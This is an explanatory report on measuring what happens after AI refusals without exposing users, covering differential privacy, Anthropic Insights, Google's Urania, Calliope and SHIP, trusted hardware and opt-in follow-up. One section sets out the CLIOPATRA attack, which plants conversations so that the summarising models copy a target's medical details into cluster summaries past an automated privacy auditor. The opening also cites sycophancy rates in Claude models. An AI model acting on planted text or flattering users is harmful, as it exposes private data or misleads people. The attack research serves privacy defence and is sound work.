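Some of these errors matter less when comparing models. In a 2026 study of people who ask Claude what to do in their personal lives, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. If a measure doubled the apparent rate for both models, the newer model's rate would still be half the older one's. A developer could compare refusals before and after a rule change in the same way, as long as the new rule didn't also change the style of the refusals and make them harder to detect.

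### Can an attacker still extract private information?

Before publishing the clusters from the pilot, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic responded that it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies.

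The Imperial team worked from published results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attacker who can also plant conversations designed to manipulate the models that summarise the data. They attacked a local copy of the tool, not Anthropic's live system. They targeted 100 synthetic medical chats, mixing each in turn with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their disease.

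The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats in a copy of the tool that ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, and its answers were almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the instructions, the strongest version of the attack named the right disease for 39% of targets. Some of those successes were guesses, and guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. A more cautious version answered only when it found a disease in a matching summary. It gave answers for 17% of targets and made no mistakes.

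Larger samples gave better protection. When Annamalai and colleagues mixed the targets with 100,000 chats, the cautious attack on Claude models succeeded for only 2% of them, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. That is still a serious failure for the people it succeeded against.

Across the four model families tested, the automated privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 cluster summaries from which the attack extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its usual reason was that the summaries contained no names or locations, but an age, a gender and a disease can be enough to identify someone the reader already knows.

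When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility and described defences it was exploring, such as better filtering of sensitive details. In the appendix to its pilot, Anthropic called planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know a study's question or dates, which the company publishes only afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic and then pass automated and human review.

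Annamalai and colleagues replied that the pilot weakens this argument, because outside researchers and people they know may learn a study's design in advance. They added that malicious users reportedly already send AI services huge numbers of automated conversations. They think the Imperial audit leaves the question open because it did not consider attackers with both this knowledge and a motive.

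Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for a random sample of all Claude conversations, since the target's conversation probably wouldn't be in the sample. It would be weaker for research on outcomes. A study of refused medical questions would select conversations on one sensitive subject, leaving fewer chats for a target to hide among. If the developer repeated the study every month, outsiders could also guess its subject and timing. Annamalai and colleagues see more promise in systems with formal guarantees, such as Urania, which uses differential privacy, though these currently lose a good deal of useful detail.

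### What happens after the chat

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool analyses conversations, not their effects in the world. Even a perfectly private and accurate version would therefore leave the main question unanswered. It would put Maria's question in the same cluster whether she phoned a pharmacist or took both medicines and fell ill.

She might come back and tell Claude what had happened. But each study in the pilot drew its own random sample from a limited period, so it would probably include at most one of her conversations. Anthropic cites this separate sampling when it argues that nobody could identify users by combining studies, and says it would revisit the argument if it began to support research over time. A study of outcomes would need to follow the same people over time.

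Tamkin and colleagues also warn that the tool is not useful for finding rare events, however serious, because it identifies patterns across many conversations. In the earlier invented example, harm followed 4 of the 20,000 refusals each month. Suppose all four people returned to describe what had happened, and the analysis covered every conversation. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the number Annamalai and colleagues used in their tests, the tool would still discard the four reports or merge them into a larger cluster about something else. Anthropic could lower the minimum until the reports appeared, but a neighbour might then recognise Maria in a cluster of only four injured people.

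## What does differential privacy guarantee, and can it still detect rare harm?

Anthropic Insights protects people by dropping small clusters, but nobody can say exactly how much protection a given minimum size provides. Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data, and the limit holds whatever else an attacker knows. However, DP adds random error to the results, which matters most when the numbers are small, as counts of serious harm usually are.

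*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes differential privacy (DP) as a data holder's promise to each person that allowing a study to use their data will not affect them, for better or worse. Suppose Maria, the baker whose question about lithium Claude refused, took both medicines, fell ill and reported it. If the developer publishes the exact number of such reports, a neighbour who knows about all the others can subtract them and learn whether Maria sent one. Under DP, the developer adds enough random noise that the published number would have been almost as likely without her report.

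### The definition

Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that are identical except that one of them also contains one extra person's data. Let *M* be the randomised procedure that turns a database into a published result. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair, in either order, and for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

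Adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), apart from a small allowance δ (delta). When ε is 1, exp(ε) is about 2.7. If the neighbour thought there was a 1% chance that Maria had reported an injury, the published number could then raise his estimate to at most 2.7%, ignoring δ. His estimate could rise to 17% when ε is 3, and to more than 99% when ε is 10. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, partly because a person's privacy losses accumulate over a lifetime in different databases.

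The allowance δ covers rare events in which the main limit fails, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that published each person's entire record with a one-in-a-million probability would satisfy the definition with δ set to that probability. In a database of 100,000 people, that procedure would expose somebody about one time in ten.

### Adding noise to the total

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) show how much noise is enough for differential privacy in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition. The amount depends on the *sensitivity* of the question, which is the most that one person's data can change the answer. For a count of people who report harm, the sensitivity is 1. The *Laplace mechanism* adds a random number *y* to the answer, drawn with probability proportional to exp(−ε|*y*| ÷ sensitivity).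 This noise has a standard deviation of √2 × sensitivity ÷ ε.

In another invented example, a developer asks 100,000 people whether they came to harm after a refusal, and 40 say yes. At an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the published number will fall between 37 and 43 about 95% of the time. The noise would be no larger with a million people. It is also small compared with chance variation, which would make a monthly count of 40 vary by about 6 even if the refusal rule stayed the same.

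The developer has to choose carefully what to count, however. If it counted messages about harm instead of people, and one person could send 50 of them, the sensitivity would be 50 and the noise about 71.

### Adding noise on each device

The Laplace mechanism requires somebody to hold the true answers before adding noise, but *randomised response* does not. *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) traces it to Warner, who proposed it for surveys with embarrassing questions. In a common version, each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Anyone who says "yes" can plausibly attribute it to the coin. A harmed person is three times as likely to say "yes" as an unharmed one, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1.

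Software on a phone can do the same thing automatically, which is called the *local model*. OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains that this protects people even if someone intercepts their answers or they distrust the organisation collecting them, but that the totals may be less accurate.

For rare harm, the loss of accuracy is fatal. At an epsilon of 1, each phone sends the true answer with probability *p* = 0.731 and the false one with probability *q* = 0.269. If nobody had come to harm, about 26,894 of the 100,000 phones would still send "yes". The 40 harmed people raise that number by about 18. The developer knows how often the phones lie and can correct for it, but the corrected estimate is very noisy. Using the variance formula in *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (2020), its standard deviation is about

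√(100,000 × 0.269 × 0.731) ÷ (0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 303

The estimated number of harmed people would be negative about 45% of the time. For the signal to be even twice the noise, the developer would need answers from about 23 million people with the same rate of harm.

Asking what kind of harm occurred adds more noise. *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation with Consistency* (2019) gives the general rule that, with *d* possible answers, a phone sends the true one with probability exp(ε) ÷ (exp(ε) + *d* − 1). With 20 possible answers, the phone sends the true one one time in eight, and the standard deviation rises to about 840. Other local methods are more accurate with many categories, but not accurate enough to recover a signal of 40.

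A developer could choose a larger epsilon. At 10, the noise in the yes-or-no example falls to about 2, but only because the phones almost always send the true answer. Google uses a local epsilon of 10 to discover new words that people type on its Gboard keyboard. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, which lists real deployments of DP, this corresponds to an epsilon of 0.32 in the central model, where the guarantee covers the aggregated output. This stronger protection applies only against those who can't see the individual reports.

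### Spending the privacy budget

Each result that a developer publishes about the same people uses up some of their privacy, hence the term *privacy budget*. If one result has an epsilon of ε₁ and another has ε₂, the two together have an epsilon of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Dwork warns that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy". For example, an analyst who asked for the same count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and reduce the noise from 1.4 to 0.14, but the epsilons would add up to 100.

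Suppose the developer publishes the harm count every month and wants each person's total epsilon for the year to stay at 1. If the same person could report every month, each count would get an epsilon of one twelfth, and its noise would rise to about 17. A count of 40 would be faintly visible above that noise, but a count of 8 would not. If the developer accepts only one report per person per year, each report affects a single month, so every month can have an epsilon of 1. To enforce that limit, however, the developer has to recognise repeat reporters, which means keeping some record of who they are.

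The guarantee also depends on what counts as "one person's data". Many systems protect a single record, such as one conversation, which the US standards agency NIST calls *event-level privacy*. If Maria discusses her illness in ten conversations, each protected with an epsilon of 1, the epsilon for Maria herself is 10, a much weaker guarantee that could let the neighbour's 1% suspicion become near certainty. The same arithmetic applies to groups, such as a family who all report the same incident. NIST calls the guarantee for a group *group privacy*, and it weakens as the group grows.

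This matters for outcome feedback because follow-up involves collecting several records about each person. Per-person protection is possible. Google's slides for a June 2026 USENIX conference describe a system that discovers labels for AI conversations at an epsilon of 1 per user. But such a system needs more noise when each user may contribute more data.

### Why a new kind of harm stays hidden

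So far, the developer has known in advance what it was counting. If it instead lets people describe what happened in their own words and publishes the categories that emerge, a category's name can reveal someone's report, however much noise is added to the count. For example, if Maria is the only person to report a seizure after combining lithium with a particular painkiller, publishing that category reveals that somebody reported it.

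Without Maria's report, the category would not exist and the probability of publishing it would be zero, so under differential privacy the probability with her report is at most δ. Each additional report can multiply that probability by at most exp(ε) and add at most another δ. With an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the probability after eight reports in total is still at most 0.17%.

The usual method is to add noise to each category's count and publish only the categories whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) traces this method to 2009 work on releasing search queries. The threshold at these settings is 14, using the formula from Urania, a system by Google researchers described below. The table compares this method with the best rule the definition permits, assuming each person reports one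 kind of harm.

| Reports of a new kind of harm | Chance of publication with a noisy threshold of 14 | Highest chance that DP permits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| 12 | 4% | 9% |
| 14 | 27% | 70% |
| 16 | 90% | 96% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

A new kind of harm with 8 reports will almost certainly stay hidden, and better engineering cannot change that at the same ε and δ. Detection can improve somewhat for categories near the threshold. Harrison and Manurangsi show that methods that release a noisy count with each category's name must publish fewer categories than methods that release only the name. A developer that mainly wants an early warning could therefore publish names alone.

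The threshold rises quickly if each person can report more than one kind of harm. With up to five kinds per person, the same formula gives a threshold of 66, and a category with 40 reports would appear only about once in 400 attempts. Harrison and Manurangsi instead measure privacy loss with Rényi differential privacy, which gives a tighter bound on the total loss when one person contributes to several categories. This makes the increase in the threshold smaller but does not eliminate it.

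### Fixed lists, pooling and a larger epsilon

The developer can avoid the threshold by writing the list of categories in advance and publishing a noisy count for every one, including those with no reports. Because the list doesn't depend on the reports, it reveals nothing about anyone. A category with eight reports would show a count of 8, give or take 1.4. With 500 categories, two or three of the empty ones would show a count of 5 or more by chance. An empty category would show a count of 8 or more in only about one publication in eight.

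A fixed list of harm categories works for harms that someone has anticipated, such as overdoses or missed diagnoses. Reports of an unforeseen harm go into "other". If that category normally receives 300 reports a month, the count will vary by about 17 from month to month, so 8 extra reports will not stand out. The developer could have someone read the "other" reports and add new categories, but that person would be reading private accounts of injuries. If they chose the new categories based on what they read, the list itself would also contain private information.

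The developer could also pool reports over time. At 8 reports a month, a new harm has 16 reports and a 90% chance of publication after two months, and publication is nearly certain after three. But by then at least 24 people have been hurt. The developer must also keep the reports for three months, whereas Anthropic's retention period for traffic on its most capable models is 30 days. If the developer checks the running total every month, each check uses more of the same people's privacy budget, because January's reports are also in the February and March totals.

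The developer could instead accept weaker privacy. At an epsilon of 3, the threshold falls from 14 to 5, and a category with 8 reports would almost always appear. Maria might well agree to this if it exposed a dangerous refusal rule two months earlier, but someone reporting an injury from illegal drugs might not. Because people who report take on the risk mostly for the benefit of future users, the developer should at least tell them which epsilon it uses and let them decide whether to take part.

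### Urania

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt by Google researchers to do what Anthropic Insights does, but with a formal privacy guarantee. Like Anthropic's tool, it first turns a short summary of each conversation into a list of numbers. A private clustering algorithm then finds groups of similar conversations and adds noise to the position of each group's centre, so that no single conversation can move the centre far. The software then assigns every conversation to the nearest centre.

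Urania then extracts keywords. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from the rest, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. The list could also leak information, so the developer either draws it from public conversations or applies a publication threshold to it.

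In the last step, a language model writes a title and a description for each cluster from its keywords alone. Calculations that use only DP-protected results don't weaken the privacy guarantee, so it holds whatever the model writes. The CLIOPATRA attack used planted conversations to get models to copy a target's details into a summary. In Urania, the model that writes the summary never receives those details.

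Liu and colleagues compared Urania with Simple-Clio, their simplified version of Anthropic's tool, on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Urania's summaries covered 91% of the topics in Simple-Clio's with the noise switched off. They covered 72% at the loosest privacy setting and only 8% at the tightest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. These settings are also not very private. The budgets for every step, including the keyword list, add up to a total epsilon of 17 at the loosest setting and 5 at the tightest, and even 5 allows a factor of about 148.

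Detail also disappears unevenly. Between the loosest privacy setting and the next one, the number of clusters fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering may systematically leave out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which, and this would be a serious gap for a developer looking for rare harm.

In one of their examples of this loss, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. Simple-Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. If "lithium" were missing from the list, Maria's conversation could end up under an equally vague heading.

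A language model acting as judge nevertheless chose the private summaries 62 to 70% of the time. I would not give this result much weight, and neither do Liu and colleagues, who suggest that human readers might be more likely to notice the loss of detail. When the judge scored the summaries separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4.

They also tested for leaks by hiding one sensitive conversation among 99 others and trying to detect its presence from the summaries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio. With only 200 runs for each, a gap that small could be chance. The case for Urania's privacy rests on the proof, which covers even attacks nobody has tried yet. But the proof applies only to single conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations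 together as an open problem.

Much of Urania's loss comes from the noisy clustering. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a later system from Google, does not use it. A model extracts keywords from every conversation, a publication threshold removes the rare ones, and a model proposes topics from those that remain. In the paper's tests, Urania got worse quickly at small values of epsilon, while Calliope declined more slowly. When the privacy budget is so tight that no keywords pass the threshold, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. An analyst could easily mistake these topics for findings because they may look sensible, even though they contain nothing learned from users.

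### SHIP

Urania and Calliope describe what a collection of conversations is about. A developer reviewing a refusal rule has narrower questions, such as which medicines people were asking about when the model refused, and how many of those who came back reported an injury. Answering these questions requires knowing how often several facts occur together, which a list of topics doesn't show.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts with the analyst's questions. A language model identifies the attributes of a conversation that the answers depend on. For the medicine question, these might be the type of medicine, whether the model refused, and the outcome the user reported. SHIP then builds a tree of categories for each attribute, from broad to specific. Some categories come from the conversations and must pass a publication threshold. This step misses uncommon categories, so a model then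 proposes other plausible ones, using a description of the dataset and the categories that have already passed.

Once a model has sorted every conversation into these categories, SHIP measures how often combinations of categories occur, adds noise, and generates a synthetic table that roughly matches the noisy figures. The rows don't correspond to real people. Analysts can query the table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget, although each attribute and each level of the tree uses a share of it at the start.

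The tests used WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic's outside researchers practised on. An AI agent answered numerical, comparison and yes-or-no questions using only what each system had published. At an epsilon of 1, it answered 63.0% correctly from SHIP's table, 45.3% from the output of the next best system, which discovers a single level of categories, and 6.0% from Urania's summaries. Raising epsilon did not improve SHIP's accuracy, which was 53.3% at an epsilon of 5 and 58.7% at 10. Because SHIP had about 838,000 conversations to count, noise was probably not the main source of its errors.

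Chen, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours SHIP. They designed SHIP to answer questions like these, whereas Urania is meant for open-ended exploration, and the reference answers used the same three-level structure as SHIP's categories. SHIP's improvement over the other question-answering systems is still large enough to be useful. It suggests that a developer with a specific question should request only the table needed to answer it, instead of summarising everything and hoping the summary contains the answer.

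SHIP takes its categories partly from a fixed list that a model writes, which helps it include rare harms. If the list contains "tremor after a drug interaction", that category can enter the table even with 8 reports. A harm will still be missing if it isn't on the list and too few users mention it. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well SHIP handles such small categories, since a system can answer most questions about 838,000 conversations correctly and get a group of 8 badly wrong.

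SHIP also had trouble with sequences. When Chen, Ni and colleagues used it to recover the order in which conversations moved between topics, it failed on the longer paths even at an epsilon of 10, because each complete path was too rare to pass the threshold. Outcomes often involve a sequence in which someone asks, is refused, tries another chatbot, and then gets hurt or finds help. A developer would do better to ask about each step separately, although this would lose some information about how the steps are connected.

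### What the noise cannot fix

DP limits what a published number reveals, but it doesn't correct errors in the underlying data. If only one in ten harmed people reports, the 40 reports stand for 400 injuries, but the developer's published estimate will still be close to 40. Noise can also make unequal data worse, because it distorts small counts proportionally more. If 36 of the 40 reports are in English and 4 are in Bengali, noise of 1.4 is a 4% error in the English count and a 35% error in the Bengali count. The slides accompanying NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* warn that DP can create or amplify systemic bias for this reason.

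False reports pass a reporting threshold as easily as true ones. A user angry about a refusal could open 20 accounts, report the same invented injury from each, and get it past a threshold of 14. An analyst who sees only protected results cannot use the usual defence of checking whether reports are suspiciously alike, so a person or program has to check for fraud before the noise is added.

DP also does not hide facts about a whole group. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part, so the study did not breach her privacy in the sense that DP protects. Similarly, a developer might publish the finding that people who take lithium often come to harm after a refusal. An employer who knew that Maria takes lithium could treat her worse because of the finding, and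 leaving her report out of the study would have made almost no difference.

The guarantee also covers only what leaves the system. In the central model, the one that can detect 40 harms among 100,000 people, the developer still holds 100,000 answers about injuries and refusals. Noise in the published total would not protect those answers if someone hacked the server, a risk NIST raises in its slides. They need another defence, such as encryption or a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer whose contents even its operator cannot read.

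## Can developers get totals without ever holding the records?

*Federated analytics* is a way of computing totals over data from many devices without the analyst seeing any individual record. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual sequence in *LAFA*. A server turns the analyst's question into a small task for each phone. Each phone computes an answer from its stored data and returns only the result, and the server combines the results into a total.

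The results also need protection, because "this person was hurt after a refusal" is sensitive even without the conversation. Developers can protect the results with noise, cryptography or special hardware, and their choice determines whom Maria has to trust.

### Whom does Maria have to trust?

In the local model, Maria's phone adds the noise, so she has to trust only the phone and its software. But rare harm gets lost in the noise, as the 40 injuries did in the earlier example.

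*Secure aggregation* avoids this by splitting each answer into pieces that mean nothing separately. Suppose Maria's phone reports a 1, meaning she was hurt. It picks a random number between 0 and 9,999, say 4,271, and sends it to one server, then sends 5,730 to a second server run by a different organisation. Both servers count like an old car's mileage display, which goes from 9,999 back to 0, so the two numbers add up to 1. Each server adds up the numbers it receives. When the servers combine their two sums, the random parts cancel and leave the number of people who were hurt.

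Maria has to trust the two organisations not to compare what they received. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) also describes a version in which phones share secrets with one another, so that a single server can read only the sum of many uploads. These systems need a lot of coordination. According to Ji and colleagues, a badly planned analysis can take many rounds, each requiring megabytes of data transfer and minutes of computing on every phone.

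A dishonest developer could also invent participants. If Maria's phone were grouped with 99 fake ones that all reported 0, the total would be her answer. Some systems therefore have every phone add a little noise, so that the combined noise hides each person's answer. This works only if enough of the other phones are real, because fake phones don't have to add any noise.

Secure aggregation works best for sums. If Maria describes what happened in her own words, her phone has to turn the description into numbers before splitting them, and the language models that fit on a phone are weaker than those on a server.

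A trusted execution environment (TEE) allows a larger model to read the description. The phone encrypts the whole answer and sends it to a server, which decrypts it only inside the protected area. The chip encrypts that area's memory. It also signs a statement identifying the program running there, a process called *remote attestation*. Noise goes only into the total, so the 40 injuries remain visible.

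But Maria now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Cheu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer doesn't collude with the company running the analysis. She also has to trust that the program has no serious flaws. If either assumption fails, an attacker could read her complete answer. Noise added on her phone would still protect her in that case.

Such flaws do occur. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the TEE system that Meta built for WhatsApp, eight of them severe. One could have let the software that manages the server read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Apple paid a researcher $150,000 in 2026 for finding a flaw in its system for private AI processing. The researcher found it using a test environment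 that Apple provides to outsiders, which is some evidence that opening these systems to inspection works.

Dividing trust among vendors can also help. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company protects AI requests that it now processes on Google's servers. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor should not be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation.

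### Google's provably private insights

Google's *provably private insights* system combines TEEs, a language model and differential privacy. Lagzdin and Ramage announced it in October 2025 in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*.

The phone first selects the data needed for a particular analysis. Before uploading anything, it gets an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in a TEE. The phone checks that the key service's software appears in a public log that is hard to tamper with. Outsiders can rebuild the software from its published source code and check that it matches the log. Google therefore can't give Maria's phone a special version that leaks data without leaving public evidence, although someone has to be looking for it.

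The phone's last step is to encrypt the data and upload it with an *access policy*, which lists the programs that may process the upload, the epsilon and delta they must use, and how many times they may include the upload in a result. The policy must also appear in the public log.

Later, the key service gives decryption keys only to programs that match the policy and run in their own TEEs. Google's other servers schedule the work and pass along encrypted files but can't decrypt them. The key service also records how much of the privacy budget each analysis has used. Google keeps this record with the decryption keys, so an operator who restarted the service to wipe the record and analyse the same data again would destroy the keys too.

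The system is less reliable at deleting data on time. The key service makes uploads permanently unreadable by erasing old keys, but it depends on a clock that the operator controls. A badly wrong clock would make phones reject the keys and stop uploading, so Google has a reason to keep it accurate. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders still can't verify the deletion date.

Inside the TEE, a language model answers a question about each upload, such as "is the user frustrated?" The software resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next. Another program counts the answers and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the TEE.

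Analysts can change the question whenever they like, because the noise hides each upload whatever the question is. This weakens consent, because the access policy doesn't include the question and Maria's phone can't check it before uploading. She might agree to help count common topics but object to a question about whether she takes lithium, even if nobody could trace the answer to her. A developer studying refusals could put the exact question in the policy, but would then have to publish a new policy each time the wording changed.

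The operator may also learn something without opening the TEE. Cheu and colleagues list the length of encrypted data, the time a program takes and its pattern of memory use as possible *side channels*. A long account of a seizure makes a bigger file than the word "no". Phones could pad every answer to the same length, which would fix that leak but not the others. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) notes that the protection in AMD's chips, which both Meta and Google use, is not meant to prevent every side-channel attack.

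Fake uploads threaten privacy here as well. The system has to limit how many categories each upload can count towards, and it sets this limit using the 83rd percentile of a sample. Suppose an attacker surrounds Maria's upload with 82 fakes that belong to one category and 17 that belong to two. Maria's upload would then be the 83rd out of 100, and an exact percentile would reveal whether hers belonged to one category or two. Google adds noise to the calculation to prevent this.

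A minimum group size, which Anthropic Insights relies on, doesn't offer the same protection, because an attacker can make a small group look large by adding fakes. Cheu and colleagues planned to add a minimum group size option to Google's system, but only for customers willing to trust the operator.

### What Google has counted so far

Google uses the system in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that records and transcribes speech. The system analyses some transcripts from people who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Gemma 3 4B, Google's small open model, sorts the transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings. Google has published an example chart of how common each topic is, produced with an epsilon of 1.

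In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon describes batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs, which would be enough for the follow-up answers in the earlier examples. But the system runs on ordinary processors, and Tandon says speed and memory are significant obstacles to using models with more than 20 billion parameters, five times the size of Gemma 3 4B. Google plans to use faster chips that can also protect the data.

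Cheu and colleagues explain that the system counted each upload as a separate unit, so a person whose phone uploads several times gets weaker protection than the "user-level" epsilon of 1 that Lagzdin and Ramage describe. Google planned to solve this by putting an identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload. Programs in the TEE could then group each person's uploads, while the other servers would never see the identifier.

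Neither account reports how accurately Gemma labels the transcripts, and nobody at Google can open a misclassified transcript to see what went wrong. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a model inside the TEE could grade the summaries that phones produce. A second model could check Gemma's topic labels in the same way, but it might make the same mistakes.

For rare harm, labelling errors could matter far more than privacy noise. Suppose 100,000 people describe what happened after a refusal, and 40 of them were hurt. If the model wrongly labels one in 1,000 of the others as hurt, it adds about 100 false injuries. The developer would receive a count of about 140, with privacy noise of only 1.4, and could easily mistake the low noise for accuracy. As with refusal labels, the developer would first need to check the model's labels against answers that people had agreed to share.

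### A proposal for counting help found elsewhere

Developers could use the same design to ask users, "Did you get help elsewhere after the refusal?" This is a proposal. Google has not described using its system for refusals or their outcomes.

A week after Claude declines to answer Maria's question about lithium, the app on her phone asks what she did next. She chooses from a short list that includes a pharmacist, another chatbot, a website and nobody, and can add a sentence of her own. The phone attaches the general subject of the refused question and the version of the refusal rule that applied, then encrypts everything. The access policy names the exact question and allows a single count at an epsilon of 1. Inside the TEE, a model reads only the written comments, because Maria classified the rest of her answer by choosing from the list.

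The developer might learn that 400 of the 1,000 people who replied had asked another chatbot, give or take one or two because of the noise. The developer could compare this figure between two versions of a rule without learning who had replied or what Maria did.

Maria's reply would have to travel separately from the chat, because the developer would receive anything she typed there. Even then, a developer that keeps chats would still have her original question, so the system would protect only what she added later. It also helps to attach as little information to the reply as possible. "Medicine" may be specific enough for the analysis, and it would reveal less than "lithium" if an attacker broke into the TEE.

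For common outcomes, the developer may not need a TEE. If 400 of 1,000 people truthfully answer "yes" to a single question about whether they asked another chatbot, noise added on their phones at an epsilon of 1 produces an error of about 30 people, or 3 percentage points, which is accurate enough to tell whether displacement is common. The developer could ask about displacement this way, which requires the least trust, and use the TEE for injuries and written comments.

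The developer would also need protection against mass false reports. Meta's system issues anonymous credentials, which show that a request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. A developer could require something similar and accept one answer per credential. This would make it harder to submit false reports in bulk, but a person with a genuine app could still submit a false answer.

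### When the developer cannot read the chats

Anthropic and OpenAI can combine such totals with what they learn from their users' conversations. Some companies now run AI models in TEEs so that they cannot read the conversations, and totals may be almost the only feedback available to them.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its devices. In 2026 it began extending the service to Google's data centres. The full protections were due to be phased in over the summer. Google has its own system, Private AI Compute, for running its Gemini models on sensitive data. In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to Meta AI in WhatsApp and a separate app without Meta being able to read the conversation.

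In Incognito Chat, the phone checks the TEE's attestation and encrypts the message so that only the TEE can open it. The message first goes through a relay run by another company, which can see who sent it but not what it contains. Meta then receives the encrypted message without the sender's identity. Christakis and Swire point out that this anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not colluding. The model answers inside the TEE, which then deletes the conversation from its memory.

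Refusals happen there too. Meta sets the rules for its safety classifiers but, as Christakis and Swire explain, never sees the refused prompt, the classifier's judgement or the refusal. Meta also hides how much traffic passes between the classifiers and the rest of the system, since this might reveal what a classifier had decided. Christakis and Swire expect that Meta will find it harder to adjust its safeguards and spot unusual cases. Meta could not use a tool like Anthropic Insights on stored conversations, because it doesn't store any.

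Some technical information leaves Meta's TEEs, including approved log entries and numerical counters. A plain counter of refusals would be risky, because if it rose just after a request arrived, staff could guess that the model had refused that request. A noisy total released once a month would avoid this.

Users can also choose to report a conversation, which sends it to Meta in readable form. Christakis and Swire expect Meta to rely partly on such reports. They also mention federated methods, a more speculative possibility that Meta's public documents don't address. If Maria reported her conversation, Meta would see her question about lithium, but a federated count would let her say that she had been hurt without revealing the question.

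However, following up is difficult when a system deletes conversations by design. According to MacRumors (2026), an Incognito Chat also disappears from the phone when the user leaves it. The app could keep a small note that a refusal occurred, but people who chose an incognito mode might reasonably object.

Google may have a better starting point. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company is developing encrypted storage for what its assistants remember, with the keys held only on users' devices. An assistant with this memory could ask about a refusal weeks later without Google being able to read the refusal or the reply. Google's examples are about continuing conversations on another device, and it presents them as possibilities, not available features.

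A company might also prefer not to know the totals. Many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known, and Christakis and Swire argue that plaintiffs have less knowledge to use against a company that cannot read conversations. A monthly total of injuries after refusals would give plaintiffs more to use, even if it identified nobody. But not collecting the total would not remove the legal risk, because plaintiffs could still argue that the company should have known about the injuries.

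## How can users be asked what happened afterwards?

An encrypted count of injuries is useful only if enough people understand the question and agree to answer it. In *opt-in outcome reporting*, users agree to tell a developer what happened after a conversation. The closest precedents are in medicine, where researchers often contact people days or weeks after a treatment.

### Following up patients in Kenya

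In early 2025 Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics a tool called AI Consult. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 39,849 visits to these clinics. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

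Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Penda also phoned patients after eight days to ask whether they felt better, and about 38.5% answered. Of the respondents whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The clinicians' decisions had clearly improved, but nobody could tell whether the patients were better off. A developer that relies on expert ratings of its model's replies could also see improvement without knowing whether users benefited.

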